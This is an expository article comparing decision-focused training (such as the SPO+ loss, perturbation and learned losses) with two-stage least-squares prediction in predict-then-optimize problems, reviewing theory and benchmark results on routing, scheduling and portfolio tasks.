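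The middle part, $b$, is zero for decision-focused training. This method estimates the parameter value with the lowest expected cost, where the cost curve is flat, so small estimation errors barely change the cost. Two-stage training with a wrong model generally estimates a value where the curve slopes, so an estimation error raises or lowers regret in direct proportion to its size. Its $b$ is therefore random and averages zero in large samples. The paper calls these two advantages of decision-focused training a "universal double benefit" because they hold for any model.

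Two-stage training can do better on the last part, $d/n$, if the model is close to correct. Whether this outweighs the other two parts depends on the amount of data. Suppose the newsvendor's demand is almost exponential, so that the figures of $133/n$ and $225/n$ still roughly hold. Suppose also that the slight misspecification adds a constant 0.1 to the two-stage seller's excess regret. The two-stage seller then does better on average than the seller who trains on decisions only with fewer than about 920 days of data.

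### What a practitioner has to check

If total cost is linear in the unknown quantities and the constraints are known, the decision requires only an estimate of those quantities' mean. Otherwise, even a perfect estimate of the mean is usually not enough.

The model also has to be right where the decision changes. An analyst can check this by taking held-out cases where the model predicts a near-tie and comparing the options' actual average costs. In the wind example, the least-squares line fails this test because it predicts a tie at a cost of 0.25, where the risky route's true cost is 0.17. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the analyst must keep a simple model that fails, Hu and colleagues note that minimising decision cost directly still approaches the best decisions the model class allows, while least squares may not.

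Decisions need more accurate predictions when the options are often nearly tied. For a linear programme, the solver's output already includes reduced costs, which measure how much the predicted total would rise for each unit of an unused option brought into the plan. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, divide each reduced cost by the length of the resulting change in the plan to get the distance to one decision boundary. If the smallest of these distances is usually much larger than the typical prediction error, a further cut in squared error will rarely change a decision.

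An analyst can't tell from the MSE alone whether there is enough data, because an unknown part of the MSE is noise. That part is the same for any two models compared on the same population, so a drop in true MSE is an equal drop in excess squared error. If the MSE on held-out cases is still falling as the training set grows, some excess remains.

Errors in the recorded costs can also raise regret. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to 20% of the training cases in a 4-by-4 grid problem, the regret of a least-squares predictor rose by 18%. In randomly generated linear programmes with noise in 30% of the cases, it rose by 28%. This noise averaged zero, so it left the conditional mean unchanged, and a larger training set would reduce its effect. But if a sensor always reported times that were too short, least squares would converge on the wrong mean.

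Finally, the theorems assume that each training case records the cost of every option, including those nobody chose. But a delivery company may know the travel times only for the roads its drivers used, or only the total time for each trip. Hu and colleagues say that learning from such partial records still needs its own analysis.

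## Training a predictor on the decisions it causes

An analyst who has to keep a model that is wrong near the decision boundary can train it to reduce regret instead of squared error, but standard training methods do not work on regret.

Most predictors learn by gradient descent. For each training case, the program calculates how the loss would change if each prediction were slightly higher or lower, then adjusts the model to lower the loss. This doesn't work when the loss is regret. Predictor A, for example, outputs $(11, 10.5)$ for routes that actually take 10 and 11 minutes, so the driver takes route 2 and loses 1 minute. If the prediction for route 1 fell from 11 to 10.9, the driver would still take route 2 and lose 1 minute. The same is true of any small change to either prediction, so the gradient of regret is zero and training doesn't correct the error. Regret changes only where the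 two predictions are equal, and it has no gradient there because it jumps.

The number of classification mistakes is a special case of regret and has the same problem. In the proof by Elmachtoub and Grigas, the decision $w$ is a number between −1/2 and 1/2, the cost $c$ is either 1 or −1, and the aim is to minimise $cw$. The best decision is the endpoint with the opposite sign to $c$, where $cw$ is −1/2. A prediction with the right sign leads to that endpoint and has no regret, while one with the wrong sign leads to the other endpoint, where $cw$ is 1/2, and has a regret of 1. Total regret is therefore the number of cases the predictor misclassifies. Minimising that number is NP-hard for many kinds of classifier, so minimising regret can be NP-hard too.

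Researchers therefore train on surrogate losses that have useful gradients.

### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive the best-known of these losses, SPO+, by replacing regret with something slightly larger that is easier to minimise. Write $z^*(c)$ for the lowest cost that any feasible decision can achieve under $c$, and $W^*(\hat{c})$ for the set of decisions that are best under the prediction. If ties go against the planner, then

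$$\text{regret} = \max_{w \in W^*(\hat{c})} c \cdot w - z^*(c).$$

Every decision in $W^*(\hat{c})$ has the same predicted cost, $z^*(\hat{c})$. For any number $\alpha$, we can therefore subtract $\alpha\,\hat{c} \cdot w$ and add $\alpha z^*(\hat{c})$ without changing the total. If we then take the maximum over all feasible decisions instead of only those in $W^*(\hat{c})$, the result can only rise:

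$$\text{regret} \le \max_{w \in S} (c - \alpha\hat{c}) \cdot w + \alpha z^*(\hat{c}) - z^*(c).$$

This bound gets tighter as $\alpha$ grows, because a larger $\alpha$ penalizes decisions with a high predicted cost more heavily. For feasible sets with flat sides, the bound equals the regret once $\alpha$ is large enough. Elmachtoub and Grigas set $\alpha = 2$, which makes the bound looser.

The remaining obstacle is $z^*(\hat{c})$, which makes the bound non-convex, so gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum. They replace it with $\hat{c} \cdot w^*(c)$, the predicted cost of the decision that is really best. This is at least as high as the lowest predicted cost, so the result is still an upper bound on regret:

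$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \max_{w \in S} (c - 2\hat{c}) \cdot w + 2\hat{c} \cdot w^*(c) - z^*(c).$$

This loss is convex in the prediction. It has kinks, but at every point it has a subgradient, which serves the same purpose as a gradient:

$$2\big(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat{c} - c)\big).$$

The vector $2\hat{c} - c$ equals $c + 2(\hat{c} - c)$, the true costs plus twice the prediction error. The training program therefore checks whether the best decision under the true costs would still be best if the error were twice as large. If so, the loss is zero and the prediction doesn't change.

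In the example, the error is $(1, -0.5)$, so doubling it gives $2\hat{c} - c = (12, 10)$. Route 2 is best under those times, while route 1 is really best. The loss is $-10 + 22 - 10 = 2$, compared with a regret of 1, and the subgradient is

$$2\big((1, 0) - (0, 1)\big) = (2, -2).$$

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this vector, so it lowers the prediction for route 1 and raises the prediction for route 2 by the same amount. With a multiple of 0.1, training goes like this:

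| Step | Prediction | SPO+ loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (11, 10.5) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (10.8, 10.7) | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | (10.6, 10.9) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | (10.4, 11.1) | 0 | 0 |

Training on squared error follows the error vector $(1, -0.5)$ instead. It corrects route 1 twice as fast as route 2 and continues until the prediction is $(10, 11)$. SPO+ training stops at $(10.4, 11.1)$, where the two predicted times still add up to 21.5 minutes instead of 21. It leaves this error uncorrected because the error is common to both routes and cannot change the choice.

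If the better of two options costs $\Delta$ less than the other and is predicted to cost $g$ less, the SPO+ loss is $\max(0, \Delta - 2g)$. The loss reaches zero when the predicted gap is half the true one. The prediction $(20, 31)$ has no SPO+ loss, despite its squared error of 500. In the classification example, the formula becomes $\max(0, 1 - 2c\hat{c})$. Apart from the scale of the predictions, this is the hinge loss, which support vector machines use in place of the number of mistakes.

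The choice of $\alpha = 2$ matters when costs are noisy. Expected SPO+ loss is lowest where the average of $w^*(c)$ equals the average of $w^*(2\hat{c} - c)$. If the costs are symmetric around their conditional mean $\mu$, then $2\mu - c$ has the same distribution as $c$, so predicting $\hat{c} = \mu$ minimises expected SPO+ loss as well as expected squared error.

### Other ways to get a useful gradient

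One alternative is to smooth the optimisation problem so that the decision changes gradually with the predictions. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, a planner with two routes would send a share $\tfrac12 + (\hat{c}_2 - \hat{c}_1)/2\lambda$ of the vehicles down route 1, within the limits of 0 and 1, and the rest down route 2. If $\lambda = 1$, the prediction $(11, 10.5)$ sends a quarter of the vehicles down route 1, and raising the prediction for route 2 by 0.1 minutes would send another 5% that way, so the gradient is no longer zero. If $\lambda = 0.1$, every vehicle takes route 2 and the gradient is zero again. A very large $\lambda$ gives a gradient everywhere, but the planner in the smoothed problem then splits the vehicles almost evenly whatever the predictions. Programs calculate the gradient by differentiating the conditions for an optimal decision. Lee and colleagues,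 whose method PEAR avoids much of this work, note that some of these programs have to solve numerically unstable equations and others can't use faster specialised solvers. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a smoothed solver to minimise a loss such as SPO+ instead of regret itself.

Perturbation methods keep the original problem and solve it for slightly different predictions. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, start from the lowest predicted cost, $V(\hat{c}) = \min_{w \in S} \hat{c} \cdot w$. If the prediction moves in the direction of the true costs $c$, then $V$ changes at the rate $c \cdot w^*(\hat{c})$, which is the true cost of the decision. They estimate that rate from two nearby points:

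$$\frac{V(\hat{c} + hc) - V(\hat{c} - hc)}{2h}.$$

With $h = 1$, the prediction $(11, 10.5)$ has a loss of 10.75, between the true times of the two routes, and a gradient of $(0.5, -0.5)$. With $h = 0.1$, the loss is exactly 11, the true time of route 2, but the gradient is zero. In a large data set, some cases will be close enough to a boundary to have a nonzero gradient even when $h$ is small. Gupta and Huang prove that, for a one-sided version of this loss, the predictor with the lowest average loss approaches the best decisions its model class allows as data accumulate, even if the class is misspecified. The proof requires $h$ to shrink and the predictions to vary smoothly. However, the loss is not convex, so gradient descent may not find that predictor.

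Shah and colleagues fit a loss to examples instead of designing one by hand. For each training case, they generate thousands of predictions near the true values, solve the optimisation problem for each and record how good the decision is. They then fit a simple function to these results and train the predictor on that function. One version of the function is squared error with a different weight for each entry, and another has separate weights for overestimates and underestimates. A quadratic version also penalises combinations of errors. The form has to suit the problem. In the earlier test with 50 resources, weighted squared error did almost as badly as ordinary squared error, while separate weights for overestimates and underestimates led to nearly perfect choices. On an inventory problem in *Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning* (2024), several learned losses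 led to high regret, which the paper attributes to uninformative gradients.

Lawless and Zhou's reweighting method refits a model with more weight on cases with high regret, which needs only weighted least squares. In the wind example, only cases with wind between 5/12 and 1/2 would gain weight, which pulls the line towards the curve where the decision changes. Most cases have no regret, so weighting by regret alone would discard them. In tests, this almost always did much worse than mixing equal weights with regret weights. Further rounds of reweighting had a negligible effect. With any such mixture, the conditional mean is still the ideal predictor if the model class contains it.

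### Where the idea came from

*Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023) traces decision-focused training to work on portfolios that Yoshua Bengio published in 1997. A working-paper version, *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1998), describes a neural network that scores 35 Canadian stocks and a trading rule that turns the scores into a portfolio. The original rule sorted stocks into good, neutral and bad by fixed thresholds, so small changes in a score usually had no effect. Bengio also built a differentiable version of the rule so he could train the network on the portfolio's growth after trading costs. This led to better financial results than training the network to minimize squared error in predicted returns.

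Bengio also argued more generally that when a network has reached its lowest squared error, small changes to its parameters would usually still change the profit, so some change would raise it. This argument applies to profit on the training data, and the gain may not carry over to new data. Bengio expected training on profit to have the greatest advantage when data are scarce and noisy, because a two-step method relies on a model that may be wrong. The theorems of Hu and colleagues favour the two-step method when the model is right.

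The idea was used in speech recognition before finance. Bengio cites research from 1991 that trained a network to get whole sequences of sounds right instead of each sound separately. In 2009, Kao and colleagues trained a predictor on the outcome of quadratic problems without constraints. Donti and colleagues extended the approach to problems with constraints in 2017 by differentiating the conditions for an optimal decision. As Lawless and Zhou recount, Wilder and colleagues adapted this method to discrete choices in 2019 by allowing fractional decisions and adding a small quadratic term. SPO+ dates from the same period and needs no such smoothing, but it requires linear costs.

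### The new losses are proxies too

SPO+ loss is never lower than regret, so if the loss is zero, regret is zero too. But noise usually keeps the loss above zero, and then the prediction with the lowest SPO+ loss may not lead to the best decision.

We can restate a small example from Elmachtoub and Grigas as a choice between two ventures. An investor can put money into either venture, split it between them, or invest in neither. Half the time, venture 1 earns 2 and venture 2 loses 1. Otherwise, venture 1 earns nothing and venture 2 earns 1. Venture 1 earns 1 on average and venture 2 earns 0, so venture 1 is the better choice.

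| Predicted profits | SPO+ loss when venture 1 earns 2 | SPO+ loss when it earns 0 | Average SPO+ loss | Venture chosen | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true averages | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both predictions have the lowest possible average SPO+ loss, so an analyst who minimises it could get either one. The true averages have a lower average squared error, at 2 compared with about 2.8 for the other prediction.

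The profits in this example are symmetric around their means but can take only two values. Elmachtoub and Grigas give another example, in which costs vary continuously but are skewed. A planner can accept either, both or neither of two jobs. Each job costs 2 on average, so the planner should decline both. But each job has a negative cost half the time, and the only prediction that minimises SPO+ loss is a cost of zero for both. All four decisions then tie, and the solver may accept both jobs, at an average cost of 4.

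Skewed costs can also make the wrong decision the only one that minimises the loss, as in the earlier example of a route that was faster on most days but slower on average.

A model that is too simple can cause the same failure even without noise, if it has to give one prediction for days with different best routes. Gupta and Huang argue that many surrogate losses implicitly rely on some predictor in the class nearly matching the observed costs, which is rarely possible under misspecification. Finding the linear predictor with the lowest regret can also be NP-hard, whereas finding one that minimises a convex loss is easy, so unless P = NP, no convex loss can always lead to the best decisions the class allows.

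A learned loss can also lead to bad decisions even when its average error is low. Shah and colleagues took sample predictions near the true values, measured the quality of the resulting decisions, and fitted learned losses to those measurements by minimising squared error. In an advertising task, they compared five such losses on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The loss with the smallest average error on the samples led to the worst decisions, scoring 0.50, while the loss with the smallest error on the predictions the trained model made led to the best, scoring 0.92. A learned loss can therefore have the same problem it was meant to solve, because a low average error is little use if the errors fall where the predictor needs guidance.

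### Learning from lucky outcomes

When costs are noisy, the option that turned out best on a given day may have been a poor choice in advance. Decision-focused methods that train on the best decision in hindsight, including SPO+, therefore learn partly from luck.

Suppose six options all cost 0 on average. One always costs 0, and the costs of the other five vary from day to day, independently and symmetrically around 0. The constant option is best in hindsight only when all five others cost more than 0, which happens on 1 day in 32. On the other 31 days, the training target is one of the variable options, although none is better on average. Schutte and colleagues show that options with more variable costs tend to be best in hindsight more often, so training adjusts their predictions more often and may neglect the steadier ones.

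Small data sets cause a related problem. In an example from Schutte and colleagues, the owner of a coffee stand decides each day whether to turn a batch of chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate, using predicted profits that depend on the temperature. In the data, one of the three was never the most profitable. To get zero training regret, a predictor only has to rank that product below the best one on each observed day. It can therefore predict a very low profit for the product at every temperature, including those between the observed ones where it would probably be the best choice. Training on squared error would at least fit the predictor to the product's recorded profits.

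Schutte and colleagues propose three changes to the target. The first compares the chosen decision with several of the best decisions in hindsight instead of only the best. The second compares it with a decision that would still be good if the recorded costs were somewhat wrong. The third averages regret over several past cases with similar features, which reduces the influence of any one day's luck. The first two changes would not affect the gradient of regret itself, because the target does not depend on the prediction, but they do affect SPO+ training, whose subgradient contains the hindsight-best decision $w^*(c)$. In tests on three problems, training with these targets generally lowered regret on new data.

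### Average regret and the worst cases

A predictor with low average regret may still cause rare decisions with very high regret. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes on 90% of days and 60 minutes on the others. Route B averages 24 minutes, so it has the lower average regret. But on the worst 10% of days its regret is 30 minutes, while route A's regret is never more than 10, so an ambulance service might prefer route A.

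Their method trains on the average regret in the worst cases, a quantity called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For each batch of training cases, the program calculates the SPO+ losses and finds the threshold $\eta$ that, for example, 90% of them fall below. It then multiplies the subgradient of a case with loss $\ell$ by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell/\eta - 1)}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight rises with the loss. Each set of features usually comes with only one observed outcome, so the worst cases include both unlucky days and situations in which the predictor is poor. In experiments, the method substantially reduced the largest regrets when some options had much more extreme costs than others.

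A route can have low regret in the worst cases and still be slow. Suppose the driver can choose between route A and a tunnel route that takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 5 minutes on the other 10%, when the tunnel is open. On its worst 10% of days, the tunnel route has a regret of 10 minutes, compared with 25 for route A. Minimising CVaR of regret therefore favours the tunnel route, although it averages 36.5 minutes and its slowest journeys are longer than route A's. An ambulance service would want route A here too, so it should minimise the CVaR of travel time instead.

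### Predictions that are no longer forecasts

A predictor trained on the decisions it causes may not produce believable forecasts. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's example of two roads with curved costs, Lawless and Zhou point out that the fitted line for one road slopes in the opposite direction to its true cost. Shah and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a planner must pick the cheaper of two agents. If the loss is the predicted cost of the cheaper agent minus that of the other, gradient descent pushes the first prediction towards minus infinity and the second towards plus infinity. The planner picks the right agent, but the predictions are useless as estimates of cost.

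This matters if anyone uses the predictions for something else. A dispatcher could not use them to tell a customer when to expect a delivery, and an analyst who compared them with recorded times could not distinguish a harmless distortion from a fault. In the two-road example, reweighted least squares gave lines that looked more like the data and still crossed in the right place.

New constraints can make a harmless distortion harmful, as they did for the SPO+ predictor when Lee and colleagues moved the start and destination in the grid problem. The subgradient suggests why. Each route uses 8 of the 40 road segments, so the two routes in the formula differ on at most 16. SPO+ training therefore corrects the predictions for at most 16 segments in each case, while squared-error training corrects all 40. SPO+ training may also rarely correct the prediction for a segment that good routes avoid.

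If the unknown quantity is a constraint, as it was for the barge operator, training also has to guard against infeasible plans. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, 2025) trains the predictor on a weighted average of two losses, one for infeasible plans and one for poor ones. The user chooses the weight, because reducing one kind of failure can increase the other.

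### The cost of running the solver

Squared-error training never has to solve the optimisation problem. Most decision-focused methods solve it again whenever the predictions change. For 1,000 training cases and 100 passes through the data, the approximate numbers are these:

| Training method | Times the solver runs |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 |
| One round of reweighting | 2,000 |
| SPO+ | 101,000 |
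| Gupta and Huang's two-point loss | 200,000 |
| Learned loss with 5,000 samples per case | 5,000,000 |

If each solution takes a tenth of a second, the solver runs for nearly three hours during SPO+ training. The learned loss would take almost six days on one processor, but its samples can be computed in parallel, so 40 processors could finish in about three and a half hours. An analyst can also reuse the learned loss to train other models. In Shah and colleagues' advertising task, learned losses could take less time than training through a smoothed solver if more than 20 processor cores were available.

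Elmachtoub and Grigas show how to write SPO+ training as a single linear or quadratic programme when the predictor is linear and the feasible set has flat sides. This avoids repeated solving, but the programme grows with the number of training cases and can become too large. Lawless and Zhou cite a study of problems with whole-number decisions in which SPO+ training worked about as well when the solver allowed fractions. Allowing fractions usually makes each problem much faster to solve. Another common shortcut is to train on squared error first and use the decision-focused loss only for the final adjustments.

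## How large the gap is in experiments

Decision-focused training takes more computation than two-stage training, so it is worth using only if it lowers regret enough to justify the extra computation. In direct comparisons, it sometimes removes most of the regret and sometimes increases it. The result depends mainly on whether the predictor can fit the true relationship, and most of the tests use predictors that cannot.

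Most tests also report regret but not prediction error, so they don't show whether the predictor that led to better decisions was less accurate. Lee and colleagues' item-selection test reports both, and in it squared-error training always gave lower MSE but higher regret.

One simulated test is simple enough that both scores can be calculated exactly. Gupta and Huang study a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a job, where the cost of saying yes depends on a feature $x$ between 0 and 2. In the hardest version, the expected cost is $2 - 4x$ up to $x = 0.55$ and −0.2 for larger $x$. A negative cost is a profit, so the planner should accept every job with $x$ above 0.5. The table compares the straight line that least squares would fit to unlimited data with the most accurate straight line that leads to the right decisions.

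| Predicted cost | MSE | Accepts jobs above | Share of attainable profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.84 - 0.74x$ (least squares) | 0.42 | $x = 1.14$ | 42% |
| $0.17 - 0.34x$ | 0.55 | $x = 0.5$ | 0% |

In the experiment, the bend in the curve hurt SPO+ nearly as much as it hurt least squares. Only Gupta and Huang's losses, which compare the solver's results at two nearby predictions, brought excess regret close to zero as the data grew. But when the true relationship was a straight line, every method lost less than 0.6% with as few as 20 training cases.

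### Making the true relationship more curved

Many later papers reuse a test by Elmachtoub and Grigas, in which a driver crosses the 5-by-5 grid with 40 road segments. Each segment has a score $s$, which is 3 plus a weighted sum of some of the five features. The segment's expected cost is $s^k + 1$, where the degree $k$ is 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. In the noisy version, a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 multiplies each cost.

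The predictor is linear in the features, so it can match the expected costs only at degree 1. At that degree, raising the score from 3 to 4.5 raises the expected cost from 4 to 5.5. At degree 8, the same increase in the score multiplies the expected cost by about 26.

Elmachtoub and Grigas trained the predictors on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. They ran each setting 50 times and measured regret on 10,000 new cases. At degrees 1 and 2, least squares and SPO+ had similar regret, though least squares had slightly less when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally had less regret than least squares.

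Mandi and colleagues repeated the noisy version in their survey, with 1,000 training cases. Least squares had the lowest regret at degree 1 and tied with SPO+ for the lowest at degree 2. It had higher regret than SPO+ and several other decision-focused methods at degrees 4, 6 and 8.

Some of this loss comes from outliers. At high degrees, a few training cases have very large costs, and squaring the errors makes those cases strongly influence the fitted line. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore also trained linear predictors on absolute error, which also ignores the route problem but is less sensitive to outliers. The noise was symmetric, so both losses had the same ideal forecast. With 1,000 cases at degrees 6 and 8, absolute error led to lower regret than squared error, but SPO+ still did much better than both. Comparing SPO+ only with least squares therefore overstates how much it gains by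 taking the decision into account.

They also compared SPO+ with random forests, which can fit a curve of any degree if they have enough data:

| Training cases | Regret of random forests at degrees 6 and 8 |
|---|---|
| 100 | Generally the highest of the four methods |
| 1,000 | Lower than least squares, but much higher than SPO+ |
| 5,000 | About the same as SPO+ |

Elmachtoub and Grigas write in their introduction that a linear model trained with SPO+ dominates random forests even when the true relationship is highly nonlinear. Their detailed results support this only for the smaller training sets. They used standard settings for the forests but tuned the linear models' penalties at those sizes, so better-tuned forests might have caught up with less data.

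In a second test, an investor chose among 50 simulated assets under a limit on risk. The pattern was similar, but the relationship had to be more strongly curved before SPO+ performed clearly better.

### Changing the predictor

Hu and colleagues used the same kind of grid but fixed the true relationship, a polynomial of degree 5, and varied the predictor. They fitted each of three types of model by least squares and again with SPO+, on between 50 and 1,000 cases, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

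| Predictor | Can it match the truth? | Better training method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the 31 polynomial terms needed | Yes | Least squares |
| Linear in the five original features | No | SPO+ |
| Kernel model, which relies most on similar past cases | Approximately, and more closely with more data | Least squares |

The first model is unrealistic because an analyst rarely knows which terms the truth contains. The kernel model doesn't require that knowledge, and with least squares its excess regret fell towards zero, only slightly behind the model with the right terms. SPO+ produced better decisions than least squares from the five original features, but Hu and colleagues note that the best decisions a simple model allows can still be poor. With enough data, an analyst free to choose both the model and the loss would have done better with a kernel model and squared error.

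This seems to conflict with the earlier test, in which a linear SPO+ model beat random forests at 1,000 cases. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. A Gaussian kernel suits smooth curves such as polynomials, and Hu and colleagues tuned its width on validation data. A forest has to approximate such curves with many flat steps. The curve was also less extreme than at degrees 6 and 8.

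The kernel comparison may be somewhat unfair to SPO+. With more than 500 cases, exact training with SPO+ took too much computation, so Hu and colleagues switched to stochastic gradient descent, which may not have reached the best fit. But least squares also did better than SPO+ with the correct polynomial terms, where they did not need to make this switch.

The size of the gap also depends on the layout of the roads. Gupta and Huang point out that when road costs are random, many routes through the grid are probably almost as short as the best one, so choosing the wrong route does little harm. They built a harder version in which either a safe route or a risky route could be best, and every other route was worse. Their loss functions did about as well as SPO+ on the ordinary grid, but clearly outperformed both SPO+ and least squares on the harder one.

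### Seven problems under one procedure

The survey by Mandi and colleagues compares two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods on seven problems:

| Problem | Data | Result for two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Routes on a grid | Simulated | First at degree 1, tied for first at degree 2, behind at higher degrees |
| Portfolio with a risk limit | Simulated | Slightly behind SPO+ except at degree 1, but well ahead of four other methods |
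| Routes on video-game maps | Images | Far behind every decision-focused method tested |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | Irish electricity prices | Behind SPO+ and several others, ahead of two ranking methods |
| Choosing items under a weight limit | Irish electricity prices and simulated weights | Behind five methods at every weight limit |
| Matching papers that cite each other | Citation records | Close to most methods in two of three versions |
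| Choosing a fifth of the items | Simulated | No comparison, because the data record only the best choices |

No decision-focused method was best throughout. SPO+ was the most consistent, though other methods often beat it. Switching from squared error to one of the other methods could easily have made decisions worse. In the portfolio problem, the four methods that made decisions worse came from research on problems with linear constraints, while the limit on risk was quadratic.

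In the matching problem, the two-stage predictor was trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the probability of a citation, so the results don't test squared error. Every method also did badly, with an average regret above 80% of the best attainable value.

Squared-error training fell behind most clearly on the game maps. A neural network had to estimate how hard each square was to cross from a picture of the terrain, and a solver then found the route with the lowest total difficulty. Regret from squared-error training grew with the size of the map. Mandi and colleagues explain that a larger map has more squares, so errors of the same size have more chances to change the route.

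But the cost of a square depends on visible terrain such as water or woodland, so a good enough network should be able to predict it closely. Tang and Khalil's network did about as well on such maps when trained with squared error as with SPO+. Using squared error on this problem therefore doesn't always produce the gap found in the survey, and differences in the networks or their training may account for it.

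In the survey, the researchers chose the settings for every method by regret on validation data. This may have helped two-stage training, because analysts who use it would normally choose settings by MSE.

However, some methods had many more settings to tune. Squared error had only a learning rate, with eight possible values, while the ranges for I-MLE, a perturbation method, allow 576 combinations. A larger search is more likely to find a good setting, but also more likely to find one that did well on the validation data by luck. SPO+ had the same eight learning rates as squared error, so the comparison between those two is the fairest.

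The predictors were linear in most of the problems. For the grid, Mandi and colleagues say that a larger network could improve accuracy, but that they wanted to test the methods on imperfect predictions. Their results therefore show how well each loss works with a limited model, not how much regret would remain if an analyst put the same effort into improving the model.

### What changed in 2025

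Two of the survey's methods smooth the optimisation problem and then train on the regret of the smoothed decision. Both did badly on the scheduling problem. Mandi and colleagues attributed this to the methods allowing fractional decisions where the real problem needs whole numbers. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* identifies another weakness. With light smoothing, the gradient is still zero for many predictions that lead to the wrong choice.

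In the paper's tests on routing, item selection and warehouse location, training the smoothed problem on a surrogate loss consistently produced lower regret than training it on regret directly. Some of the survey's poor results may therefore come from a training flaw that researchers now know how to avoid, and its ranking of methods is already partly out of date.

The 2025 tests also used larger problems, including 20-by-20 grids, 500 items and 250 customers. Training on squared error was still the fastest but often led to higher regret. Combining a surrogate loss with a fast approximate solver gave the lowest or second-lowest regret on all three types of problem, and often took a third or less of the training time of the leading alternatives.

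All these tests used linear predictors for relationships of degree 6, which the paper describes as a common way to show that decision-focused training can work with a misspecified model. The results are useful for comparing decision-focused methods with each other, but they provide little evidence about whether training on squared error would do worse than decision-focused training with a better model.

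Decision-focused training is also getting faster. In the survey's scheduling problem, SPO+ and three other methods took almost 100 times as long as squared error for each pass through the data. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) introduces a method that solves the decision problem only occasionally, instead of at every training step. Each solution shows how much one more unit of each scarce resource, such as a worker's time, would be worth. Until the next solution, training subtracts the value of the resources each option uses from that option's predicted value, so the predictor learns which options are worth the resources they use. On matching and item-selection problems, the method did as well as or better than leading decision-focused methods, with far fewer calls to the solver.

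This weakens the objection that decision-focused training is too slow, but the method applies only to problems where the planner must pick exactly one option from each of several groups, such as one job for each worker. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues say that five of the survey's seven problems can take this form.

### Real prices, deliveries and returns

The survey's two tests with real Irish electricity prices deserve more weight than the polynomial grids, because researchers can choose how badly a linear model will fit simulated data. The prices cover every half-hour from November 2011 to the end of 2013. A linear model predicted each price from eight features, including the official price forecast, the weather and the expected demand for electricity.

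In the scheduling problem, a planner assigned 10, 15 or 20 jobs to three machines a day ahead, aiming to use electricity when it was cheap. SPO+ had lower regret than squared error in all three versions. It also did better in the item-selection problem, although that test was less realistic because the researchers calculated the value of each half-hour by multiplying its price by an invented weight and adding noise.

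These results show that a linear model can make errors that affect decisions even when nobody designed it to make them. But neither test included a flexible model trained on squared error, so we don't know whether a better forecaster would have closed the gap.

The survey also describes a study on real data in which decision-focused training had no advantage over two-stage training. The study aimed to reproduce the delivery routes that planners preferred. The researchers attributed the result to having fewer than 200 training cases, but Bengio had expected training on profit to help most when data were scarce.

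Gupta and Huang tested their loss functions on monthly returns from 12 US industry portfolios. The features were the previous month's returns, with added noise to make the problem harder. Their loss functions did noticeably better than SPO+ and least squares, but every method earned about half or less of what the best policy would have earned. One month's returns contain little information about the next month's, and changing the loss function can't make up for that.

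The test is also weak evidence of how an investor would do in future. Gupta and Huang drew up to 1,600 training cases at random from ten years of data, or about 120 months. The test cases came from the same ten years, so the same months could appear in both sets with different noise. A stricter test would train on earlier months and measure regret on later ones.

Economists found a gap between accuracy and profit long before these benchmarks existed. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why firms pay for professional interest-rate forecasts that are often no more accurate than naive ones by conventional measures. They compared the profits a trader could have made from the forecasts and found that a low root-mean-square error was a poor guide to profit, and that how often a forecast got the direction of change right was a better one. A trader who bets on whether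 rates will rise or fall has a single decision boundary at zero change, so a forecast can be far too high or too low and still lead to the right bet.
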